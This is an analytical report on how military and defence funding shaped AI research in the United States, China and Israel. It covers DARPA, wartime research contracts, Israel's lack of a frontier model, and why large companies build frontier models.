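For decades the American armed forces paid for much of the university research that trained the country's AI researchers. Defence ministries can also buy new products before anyone else wants them, and give researchers data and problems that only the state has. Any of this help can fail to reach civilian companies if the work is secret, the product suits only soldiers, or the military project takes engineers whom civilian projects need.

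Public research money can lead companies to spend more of their own money on research, which economists call crowding in. A company with a defence contract may do this because it hopes for larger orders later, or because the funded work makes its other projects easier. The contract may also reduce the company's own research spending, which is called crowding out, by paying for research it would have done anyway or by pulling staff away from civilian products.

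### DARPA and the universities

The United States founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, in 1958, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. DARPA has no laboratories. Its programme managers choose a problem and pay universities and companies to work on it. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, funded a project on "machine-aided cognition" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and similar work at Stanford, as Defense Media Network reports. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI's growth depended largely on public money, and most of the federal funding came from DARPA and other defence bodies.

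Defence money paid for much of the university research and training that built AI capability. A professor with a DARPA grant could hire doctoral students and publish the results, and the students could then take civilian jobs. Federal agencies, both defence and civilian, supplied roughly 70% of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering from 1976 onwards, according to the National Academies.

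DARPA (2018) divides its AI work into waves. From the 1960s it supported programs that followed handwritten rules, which worked on narrow tasks but failed easily. From the 1990s it helped develop programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, as today's language models do. According to Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, defence and civilian agencies also supported the neural-network research of David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, however, left Pittsburgh for Toronto partly because he didn't want to depend on military money.

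DARPA has sometimes achieved a lot just by setting a problem. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert, and the best entry drove about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford, later started Google's driverless-car project.

DARPA's more recent choices had less to do with frontier AI. In September 2018 it announced a $2 billion campaign for a third wave of AI, meant to overcome the limits of statistical learning. The year before, Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and companies then reached the frontier by training much larger statistical models.

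The link with universities may also have weakened. CSET's *Summary of Spurring Science*, which covers federal AI grants from 2017 to 2023, reports that companies received an unusually large share of this money compared with other fields, and that parts of the defence department seemed to prefer funding them. Exact totals are hard to establish because the government doesn't report its AI research spending in a standard or timely way, according to SCSP (2024), an American policy group. Counting papers doesn't solve the problem, because defence money can fund a university paper that has no author from the defence department, as CSET points out.

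Secrecy can stop defence research from spreading. During the Second World War Britain built Colossus, an electronic computer for breaking German codes, and kept it secret until the 1970s. The US Army, by contrast, paid for a computer called ENIAC, showed it to the press in 1946 and let its designers teach a course on such machines that summer. Britain kept some of what it had learned, because some of the wartime codebreakers helped to build computers at Manchester University, but they couldn't tell anyone about their earlier work.

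### Wartime contracts and later technology clusters

The strongest evidence that military research can change where invention happens comes from the Second World War. For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The office signed 2,254 contracts with 461 companies and universities between 1940 and 1945, and spent more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the wartime peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the modern share.

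Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county. They measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that the office had funded, then compared patent numbers from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, clusters that would later receive a lot of money grew no faster than the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than those that had received none.

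New companies started in these places and others moved in. Wartime contractors and improvements to wartime inventions were not the main source of the growth. Around Boston, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, patents in communications and computing rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, then rose again to more than ten times that level by 1965. Boston had not been an electronics centre before, but the laboratory drew physicists and engineers from all over the country, and many stayed.

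It is less certain how much the country as a whole gained. If two clusters have 100 inventors each and 20 move from one to the other, the larger cluster then has 50% more inventors than the smaller, but the country has no more than before. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared countries, and found that American patenting in the wartime technologies rose relative to foreign patenting after 1945. That suggests a national gain, although Britain and France were recovering from much greater destruction.

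The war was an extreme case in other ways. The government had paid for very little research outside agriculture before 1940, so the increase was enormous, and the government chose projects for their military urgency. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the war. They also attribute Silicon Valley's growth mainly to later events.

### Crowding in across industries

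In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied more ordinary times, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on companies in France. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, or to those in trouble, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics. When a country's defence research budget rises, industries that usually receive a large part of it get more money for reasons that have little to do with their own prospects.

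They found crowding in, with privately funded research in an industry rising by roughly 5% when government-funded research rose by 10%. In an industry with $200 million of public research and $1 billion of private research, an extra $20 million from the government would bring in about $50 million from companies. The companies hired more research staff, so the extra money didn't simply raise the pay of existing engineers. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, so the country paying for the research doesn't keep all of the benefit.

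This average is not a sensible guide to AI today. A 5% rise in private investment in American AI companies would have been about $14 billion in 2025. If the government spent $5 billion a year on AI research, a 10% increase of $500 million would have to attract that $14 billion for the average to hold. Few investors in large language models are likely to respond that strongly to defence spending. The estimate is more useful for industries such as aerospace, where the government funds much of the research.

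### The military as a first customer

A new product is often too expensive or unreliable for ordinary buyers. An army may buy it anyway, and the manufacturer can use the orders to improve it and lower its price. American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, when few civilian customers could afford them. Developers of language models have needed such orders much less, because millions of people were willing to use early versions.

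Military orders can also lead companies to develop technology that no civilian customer will buy. DARPA (2018) presented a budget request for 2019 in which about three quarters of the defence department's research and development money would go to military systems. A company that spends years on a radar-absorbing coating may learn little that helps it with anything else.

The US Air Force accidentally created a good test of how much it matters whether a funder specifies what it wants. Its small-business research programme had always asked for specific products, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of award.

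Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force ranked them by score and funded those above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so later differences between them probably come from the award. The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. The averages below are calculated from the ratios that Howell and colleagues report.

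| Outcome by early 2023 | Average, % of companies | Effect of winning an open award, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | 17 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 7 | +12.0 |
| At least one patent | 11 | +8.9 |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It only made the company more likely to win another award from the same programme, so some companies could live on small military grants without selling much to anyone.

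Open competitions attracted younger companies, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied for conventional ones, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked because companies could adapt something they were already developing for civilian customers, then show investors that the military was interested. None of the programme's projects are classified, which Howell and colleagues consider typical of most defence research, so secrecy was not an obstacle.

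The best-known new supplier from the open competitions is Anduril, which makes drones and military software. It won its first government contract this way in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril shows that the programme can find capable companies, but it also had venture capital and its products are for the military, so it isn't an example of defence money building a general-purpose model.

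### Computer weather forecasts in the 1950s

Weather forecasting was one of the first civilian uses of large computers, and the countries that led in it had some of the advantages that matter in AI. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) traces how five countries moved from forecasts based on human judgement to forecasts that a computer calculated from the equations of physics.

The US Navy paid for a group of meteorologists at Princeton under Jule Charney. In 1950 they borrowed ENIAC, the Army's computer, and worked on it for 33 days and nights. Their forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate, so it was useless in practice. The weather services of the Air Force, the Navy and the civilian government then set up a joint unit, which was issuing computer forecasts by 1955.

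Sweden began forecasting the weather by computer a year earlier. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish meteorologist who had built up the field in the United States, returned after the war to a new professorship in Stockholm and invited many foreign colleagues to visit. The American government had signalled in 1948 that it would restrict computer exports, so Sweden built its own computer, BESK, which was briefly the fastest in the world. Sweden's civilian weather service thought the new method too experimental, so Rossby asked the air force, which agreed partly because the cost was small compared with the rest of the military budget. In September 1954 the computer forecast the winds for an exercise in which 45,000 troops practised for nuclear fallout.

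| Country | First computer for forecasting | Regular computer forecasts | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 | Air force |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 | Army, Navy, Air Force and civilian weather service |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 | University of Tokyo, a newspaper and the weather agency |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 | Weather service |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 | Weather service |

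The two leaders in computer weather forecasting both had military money, which fits the idea that armed forces will pay for things that civilian agencies consider too risky. But Britain came last even though its weather service was part of the Air Ministry. Its first computer ran about 300 operations a second, compared with 12,000 for the American one that Japan bought the same year. British forecasters had also chosen a more demanding method, and the head of their research programme didn't much want computers to replace forecasters. A new director introduced computer forecasts within about a month of arriving in 1965.

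Japan had good researchers but little money. Its group published several papers in 1950, the year of Charney's result, although many of the graduate students had to work part-time as tutors. Almost a dozen of them later emigrated to American universities. Japan evidently kept enough people to produce regular forecasts before Canada and Britain did, but the United States gained researchers whose early training Japan had paid for.

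The parallel with early computer weather forecasting is weakest on cost. In 1954 one professor could get access to the best computer in Europe with a modest contribution from an air force. The chips for a frontier training run are now worth more than most defence ministries spend on AI research. The customers also differ, since governments and airlines were the main users of early computer forecasts, whereas companies can sell a language model to almost anyone. Yang notes that Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, is probably the leading developer of AI weather models today.

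### Police data in China

States have some data that companies can't easily collect, such as video from street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) investigated whether access to these data helped Chinese facial-recognition companies develop civilian products. The government customers were police and other public-security agencies rather than the armed forces, but the mechanism could work the same way for military data.

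Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 such companies and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted a public-security contract as rich in data if it came from an area with more surveillance cameras per inhabitant than the median. All the companies in the main comparison had won a public-security contract, so the prestige and income of working for the police should not explain the result.

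Companies that won data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial software products over the next three years than companies that won data-poor ones, an increase of 20% over their pre-contract average. They also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for company size and age, contract value and local wealth.

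A contract like this supplies data but also takes engineers away from commercial work. If a company with 100 engineers moves 20 of them to police work, the other 80 must each produce 25% more for its commercial output to stay the same. The data can make that possible if the company uses the same trained algorithm to find a suspect in a crowd and to count customers in a shop. Commercial output rose after both data-rich and data-poor contracts, so the competition for engineers didn't outweigh the benefits in this industry.

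Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, had doubts about an earlier version of the paper, whose results seem to imply that companies can immediately transfer everything they gain from police data to commercial products. Bombardini suggested distinguishing between products that should benefit from the data and products that should not, and asked whether the government restricts how companies use the data. The measure is also weak because it counts software registrations, and a company can register several minor products more easily than one good one. However, the result was much the same when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases.

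Government demand also affects which products companies develop. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that Chinese authorities buy more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. That demand may have helped China lead in facial recognition. But street video is of little use for training a model to write code, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not start out in facial recognition.

### China's defence-linked universities

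Seven Chinese universities, often called the Seven Sons of National Defence, have especially close ties to the defence industry. They include Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Harbin Institute of Technology. They train engineers for makers of aircraft, missiles and ships, and their graduates also work for civilian technology companies.

Nobody seems to have published the share of staff at China's leading AI laboratories who studied at these seven universities. The available evidence points mostly to other universities. None of the four largest contributors to the 2026 ICLR conference belongs to the group, and neither do the universities where the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot studied. The Hoover Institution's records of DeepSeek authors could provide a first estimate, but the mistaken identities in them would need correcting.

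The share is much higher under a broader definition. Tsinghua and several other leading universities also do military research, and if they count as defence-linked, such universities trained a large part of China's AI workforce. MIT would also count, because it runs a large laboratory for the Pentagon. The label alone is not enough to establish who paid for a particular student's training or what the student worked on.

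China also has a national policy of military-civil fusion, which is meant to move technology, people and money between the armed forces and the civilian economy. American officials often cite it as a reason to treat Chinese AI companies as part of the military system. In 2025 one unnamed official said that DeepSeek was supporting China's armed forces, without publishing the evidence. If true, this shows the military benefiting from a model that a private company had already built. Showing that the policy helped create the model would require evidence that military money, chips or data went to DeepSeek before R1.

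### Pentagon contracts and private spending

Howell and colleagues describe a shift in military technology from specialised machines such as nuclear submarines towards fields in which civilian companies do much of the innovation. Language models are one such field. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, less than 0.3% of what private investors put into American AI companies that year. Even DARPA's entire budget request for 2019, $3.4 billion for all fields of technology, would be 1.2% of that investment.

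The order of events also suggests that capability came before military orders. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it still prohibited military use, and removed that ban in January 2024. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after its employees protested, and it is still one of the three strongest developers. If frontier models had depended on military orders, turning those orders away should have hurt these companies.

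The published contracts may understate the military's importance. Intelligence agencies don't disclose everything they buy. A government that considers AI vital for defence may also approve power stations and data centres faster, or restrict chip exports to rivals. These measures could affect who reaches the frontier without appearing in any research budget, but they mostly help companies that already have the staff and capital to build a model.

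### Military budgets and frontier models

The United States and China also have the world's two largest military budgets. Like their large numbers of researchers, this is weak evidence of what caused their lead in AI, because they have the two largest economies as well. Russia has the third-largest military budget and a long tradition of strong mathematics teaching, but no leading model. Israel's military units train many technical specialists, and it has no leading model either.

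Defence money helped cause American strength in computing. The studies of wartime contracts and of defence budgets both compare similar places or industries before and after defence funding changed, and both find more private activity afterwards. Without DARPA, American universities would probably have trained fewer AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s, when few companies would have paid for the work. Civilian money could also support AI research, as it did for Hinton's group in Canada, but no civilian funder of AI in those decades spent on DARPA's scale.

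That history explains less about which countries lead now. Researchers everywhere can read what DARPA's grantees published, and DeepSeek could use those methods without China having paid for them. Since about 2017 the decisive spending has come from companies, and defence ministries have mostly bought the results. Defence links therefore now look more like a feature of large, rich states than a cause of frontier capability. A smaller country that raised its defence research budget could reasonably expect more private research and some new companies, but it would still need funding for the chips.

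## Israel: military technical training without a frontier model

Israel's armed forces choose some of the country's most able 18-year-olds and train them directly, whereas DARPA paid universities to train researchers. Many later start or join technology companies. The technology industry produces about 17% of Israel's economic output and more than half of its exports, according to *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds start-ups. Israel still has no frontier model, and the agency recommends against competing to build one.

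### From conscript to founder

Israel conscripts most of its Jewish citizens at 18, usually for two to three years. The army tests them beforehand, and its technical units get an early choice of the highest scorers. Unit 8200 intercepts communications and breaks codes, and Unit 81 builds equipment for military intelligence. Talpiot, a programme that began in 1979, takes a few dozen recruits a year. They study physics, mathematics and computer science at university and then spend several years in military research.

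At 20, one of these recruits may be running a project that other soldiers depend on, while most students of that age elsewhere are still sitting exams. Adiri and Lotan (2026), in *The Silicon Dome*, compare the army to an elite research university and list machine learning, cryptography and systems architecture among the subjects it teaches.

Founders who served in the units know which of their colleagues were good, so they can hire a team without much guesswork. Investors also treat service in a well-known unit as a credential. In Zvi's *Is Israel missing the AI infrastructure wave?*, an Israeli investor describes a cycle in which engineers from these units found companies, raise capital and train the next generation.

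Military service also delays academic training. Someone who starts a first degree at 21 may not finish a doctorate until 30. Founders of security companies rarely need a doctorate, but the Israel Innovation Authority says companies developing AI models need researchers with advanced degrees.

The agency also rates the army's AI training lower than Adiri and Lotan do. It says the army is not yet a significant source of AI specialists, although it is one of cybersecurity specialists. A new programme is meant to train about 100 people a year to research master's level during their service. The agency's view is probably more reliable, because it reports this weakness despite having an incentive to promote Israeli talent, whereas Adiri and Lotan are campaigning for a national technology programme.

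### How much is selection

Lists of successful founders who served in these units are poor evidence that the training made them successful. Suppose the units take the 1,000 highest scorers among 50,000 conscripts, and that one in ten of those 1,000 would have founded a company wherever they served, compared with one in a hundred of the other 49,000. The units' alumni would then found 100 companies and the other conscripts 490. Alumni would be 2% of the conscripts and 17% of the founders, even if the units had taught them nothing.

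Neither Adiri and Lotan nor Zvi compares alumni with equally able people who served elsewhere. A good test would follow recruits who narrowly passed or failed selection for a unit, much as Howell and colleagues compared companies on either side of the US Air Force's cutoff. The army doesn't publish the scores this would require.

Selection could plausibly account for most of the alumni's success, but it explains their choice of industry less convincingly. A gifted 18-year-old could become a physicist or a banker, so the fact that so many alumni went into network security suggests that their military work influenced them. However, selecting able recruits doesn't add able people to the country. Israel gains only if service makes them more productive or introduces them to teammates they would not otherwise have met.

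### Security, chips and foreign research centres

Security companies are the clearest product of Israel's military technical training. In 1993, after serving in Unit 8200, Gil Shwed co-founded Check Point, one of the first companies to sell firewalls. Google's $32 billion purchase of the cloud-security company Wiz is the largest deal in Israeli technology history.

Israel is also strong in computer hardware. Mellanox developed the fast connections that link AI chips in data centres around the world, and Nvidia bought it for $6.9 billion. Hailo makes a processor that runs AI models inside cameras and other devices on 2.5 watts. Mobileye is the best known of the companies that apply AI, and its driver-assistance technology is in more than 230 million vehicles. The Israel Innovation Authority counts 123 Israeli companies working on AI for the physical world, such as robots and sensors, with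 more than $12 billion in venture capital between them. It counts 2,350 AI companies in total, up from 1,250 in 2021.

Not all of this comes from the army. Mobileye's founder, Amnon Shashua, for example, is a professor at the Hebrew University. Soldiers move to civilian companies more easily than military technology does. The agency says AI developed in defence research rarely moves to the civilian market in a structured way, and it wants a new research institute to help with that transfer.

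Foreign companies have more than 400 research centres in Israel. Nvidia's centre, its largest outside the United States, has 5,000 employees, and the company plans to double that number. These centres pay well and keep engineers in the country, but their staff work on problems that head offices choose. According to the agency, the centres do less work on core AI models than they could. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had opened an office in Israel when the agency published the draft in April 2026.

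### AI21 Labs

Israel's main attempt at a general-purpose language model came from AI21 Labs, which Shashua founded in 2017 with Yoav Shoham, another professor, and the entrepreneur Ori Goshen. In August 2021 the company released Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, published 15 months earlier. AI21 was then close to the frontier, at least in model size.

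AI21's Jamba models, which first appeared in 2024, used an unusual design that needs less memory for long texts, but they were not among the most capable of their time. In May 2026 the company cut its staff from 180 to 70, and Shashua left in July, according to אורבך (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, on the Israeli news site ynet. The business newspaper Globes reported in November that AI21 had changed its business focus four times. Shoham and Goshen still run the company and have a new product that Nvidia supports.

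AI21 has raised $636 million in total, less than private investors put into American AI companies on an average day in 2025. Even before its staff cuts, AI21 had fewer than half as many employees as the number of people OpenAI credited for GPT-5.

Most other Israeli developers have chosen narrower models. Zvi names Enigma, which builds models for robots, and Corma, which is developing one for cyber defence. A government programme has paid for open language models in Hebrew and Arabic. Safe Superintelligence, led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is the exception, and has offices in Tel Aviv and California. The Israel Innovation Authority cites the company's $32 billion valuation as evidence that a frontier company can operate in Israel. But the founders said in 2024 that they would sell nothing before building a superintelligent system, so the valuation mostly reflects investors' faith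 in the staff.

### Who bought Decart

Decart, founded in Tel Aviv in 2023, began with software that lets AI models do more work on each chip. A model's calculations run as many small programs called kernels, and combining several kernels into one can save time and memory. Decart later used this software to build its own models, which generate video and virtual environments.

In August 2026 Bloomberg correctly reported that Anthropic was negotiating to buy Decart for $6 billion, but the deal fell through in September. According to Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026), Decart's founders had already turned down a higher offer from Nvidia because they and their shareholders preferred Anthropic's shares.

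Reports differ on why Anthropic did not acquire Decart. Bloomberg suggested that Anthropic might have found the technology less impressive on inspection, or decided that it could build something similar itself. Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026) reports that people close to Decart blamed a demand to move its centre of operations, including about 100 employees, from Tel Aviv to San Francisco. They had an interest in protecting the technology's reputation, but a later offer gives their account some support.

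On 23 November Amazon announced that it would hire Decart's founders and research team and buy its core technology. The reported price is $7.5 billion, nearly twice Decart's valuation in May, and the deal doesn't include Decart's own models (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). Amazon wants the software so that its Trainium chips will be faster and cheaper to use. Decart's chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, says that joining Amazon gives his team scale (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*).

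### The strategy of April 2026

In a draft report, the Israel Innovation Authority claims, based on LinkedIn figures, that Israel has the world's highest concentration of AI talent per head. Israel ranks eleventh in Zeki's count. The agency still concludes that such advantages "could not fully compensate" for the limits of a small economy competing with the largest powers.

The agency says Israel lacks the computing power, capital and companies to compete in the race to build ever more general models, and that any breakthrough will come from Silicon Valley or China. It wants Israel to concentrate instead on applications, data-centre technology and AI for the physical world. It would also like to attract research teams from OpenAI and Anthropic.

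The draft's argument that large language models are becoming a cheap, standard product already looks weak. It rests partly on the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena, which had narrowed from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. But the best open-weight model is well behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's October index. If the leading models stay well ahead, Israeli applications will depend on a few foreign suppliers. That would make the agency's plan riskier, but it wouldn't make a frontier model any more affordable.

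### From 4,000 chips to 100,000

Israel's national supercomputer has about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The cloud company Nebius runs it, and the government subsidises about 1,000 of the chips. According to an opinion article in The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, 70% of the subsidised chips are for companies training models and 30% are for academic research groups.

The subsidies suit small projects. The Israel Innovation Authority's example is a start-up that needs 3,000 chip-hours a month and would otherwise pay about $200,000 a year. At 3,000 chip-hours a month, the start-up would take 48 years to use as many chip-hours as Meta needed to train Llama 2 70B. The B200 is roughly seven times as fast as the chips Meta used, so the training itself would take about seven years.

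If a single developer had the whole supercomputer for 100 days, and the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, it could perform about

4,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is 37 times as many as it took to train Llama 2 70B, and enough to train a serious language model. But the machine probably draws about 7 megawatts, while the largest training runs in the AI Index drew more than 100.

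By mid-August 2026 the government had approved a much larger plan, with a target of 100,000 processors. In VC Cafe's *Israel's $30B AI Sovereignty Bet* (2026), the investor Eze Vidra cites an outside estimate that it could cost $20 billion to $30 billion or more. That range is 4% to 6% of Israel's annual economic output and, per chip, several times the price of the existing supercomputer. That machine cost a little over 500 million shekels, or about $38,000 per chip, so 100,000 chips at the same price would cost $3.8 billion. The outside estimate also allows for power, cooling and regular replacement of the chips, so it may cover many years of spending.

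If the new processors were all B200s, they would draw roughly 180 megawatts, enough for a training run on the scale of the largest in the AI Index. They would equal about 1.3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world total kept growing at its recent rate, that share would fall to 0.4% a year later, so a target without a firm budget and date could quickly fall behind.

The government also intends the processors for many users, including businesses, universities, ministries and the armed forces. Part of the motive is independence. The Israel Innovation Authority mentions that Microsoft has restricted defence-related uses of its services and that undersea cables are vulnerable in a war. The plan's priorities are AI for cybersecurity, AI for the physical world and defence against deepfakes. Vidra, who supports the plan, doesn't expect Israel to outspend the leading developers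 either. The plan could remove much of Israeli companies' chip shortage, but the agency's judgement about frontier models would still largely hold.

### Why Israel fell behind

Israel was closer to the frontier in 2021 than it is now, and a shortage of compute and capital is the most convincing explanation. The army, the home market and the universities changed little over those five years, while the cost of building a leading model rose enormously. Israeli start-ups raised $15.6 billion in 2025, just over 2% of what Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle were expected to invest in 2026. The war that began in October 2023 and AI21's changes of direction probably also contributed.

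A lack of relevant engineering skill is a less plausible explanation. Training a large model depends on fast connections between chips, which Nvidia bought Mellanox for, and efficient kernels, which Amazon bought Decart for. But engineers who can make chips run faster don't necessarily know which data and training methods will produce a better model, and researchers learn much of this by running large experiments. Israel's strength in security may matter more because it influences what founders choose to build. A security start-up can win customers with a small team and modest servers, so it is a much safer investment than a company developing a language model.

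If the money arrived, a shortage of researchers would probably be the next obstacle. If one in twenty of the 5,190 Israelis in Zeki's count had the right skills, a laboratory could choose from about 260 people, roughly half the number credited for GPT-5. The Israel Innovation Authority says universities have too few AI lecturers, and its survey with the Samuel Neaman Institute found that application companies alone were short of 2,400 AI experts. Israel has also had no large wave of skilled immigration since the 1990s, whereas about two thirds of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born abroad. The Authority's remedies include a visa for AI experts and retraining for physicists and mathematicians.

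The JC reports that foreign buyers accounted for 98% of the value of Israeli technology mergers and acquisitions in 2025, or 91% without the very largest deals. Some buy very early, as when Nebius paid between $100 million and $130 million for a ten-month-old start-up (Globes, 2026, *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize*). These sales are mostly a result of Israel's small scale, since Decart would still have been far too small to train a frontier model if it had stayed independent. Over a longer period, they may also be a cause of that small scale. Connecting AI chips has become a very large business for Nvidia, and an independent Mellanox might by now have had the money to back an Israeli laboratory.

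The small home market can't fully explain the lack of a frontier model either, because Israeli security companies have the same home market and sell mostly abroad. But security companies can start with one product and grow on the revenue, which a frontier model developer can't do. Few Israeli companies could have matched Amazon's offer for Decart, let alone paid for the training runs that would have followed.

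## Why frontier models come from large companies

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, in Stanford HAI's first count. Universities built one on their own and five with companies. Other organisations built the remaining two. The revised count includes more models, but the companies' share is almost the same, at 91%. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) released 44% of the models in the first count.

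Epoch AI's criteria exaggerate the gap a little. A company can get a model onto the list just by spending a few million dollars on training. An academic model usually has to set a record or be highly cited, and a model from 2025 has had little time to gather citations. Universities also contribute more than the single model suggests. Tsinghua is credited on four models in the count, so it must have built at least three of them with partners. Even so, no university produced a frontier model in 2025.

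### What a frontier laboratory spends

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, roughly twelve times its estimate for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It also found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-4, with chips and other hardware making up most of the rest and energy 2% to 6%.

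A university that raised the money for one such training run would still need far more to operate a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments and for models that OpenAI never released.

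Anthropic's accounts became public in autumn 2026, when the company applied to list its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this was the expense for the first six months of the year, or $49 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic spends the cost of training Llama 2 70B about every half hour, although the total presumably includes serving customers.

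Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and counts it among the smaller arrangements. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025 would pay for less than three weeks of it. In September, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put the total at $518 billion. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals may cover different contracts, and either would take years to spend.

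The teams that build frontier models are less unusual in size than their budgets. OpenAI credited 483 people for GPT-5, DeepSeek's papers have a few hundred authors, and Google's paper on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. A large university employs that many researchers, though not on one project.

What universities lack most obviously is chips. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that they could typically use between one and eight AI chips for days or weeks at a time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so a group with eight H100s running at 40% of their maximum would need

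(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 5,000 years.

Training Llama 2 70B would take the same group about eight years. Some universities have many more GPUs for their researchers to share. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, but training Grok 4 would take about 130 years using the whole cluster full-time.

### Sales that pay for the next model

Training is a fixed cost, so the developer pays the same amount however many people use the model. Recovering a $2 billion development cost takes $20 from each user if 100 million people pay for the model, but $1,000 from each if only 2 million do. A developer that sells worldwide can therefore afford a much more expensive model than one that serves a single small country, and the revenue helps to pay for its next model.

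Anthropic went from relying on investors to relying on customers in about a year. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It still made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so customers covered only about a third of its costs. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The company spent 55% of that revenue on compute and infrastructure.

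The filing also shows a loss of $80.7 billion, which Mowshowitz explains is an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and had to record a loss on them when the company's value rose. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

A new AI developer needs money to operate for years before it earns much revenue. Some raise it from investors. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, about 220 times as much as Israel's AI21 Labs. Others use the profits of another business. Google has its advertising, and DeepSeek's early money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded. With a rich company funding it, DeepSeek could get close to the frontier without first selling much AI. Universities rarely have either source of money. Their grants end after a project, and they usually give the results away.

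### Researchers who left for companies

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of new AI doctorate holders from North American universities who went into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020, and that companies were hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

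Gofman and Jin recorded well over a hundred departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. In their work on start-ups, they found that students suffered when these professors left. Most of the harm to a country comes later, because universities with fewer professors can train fewer students.

Most of the shift seems to have happened by 2020. An earlier edition of the AI Index reported that 71% of new doctorate holders went into industry in 2022, hardly more than in 2020. But universities have kept many established researchers. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang's group of Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States included almost as many professors as company employees.

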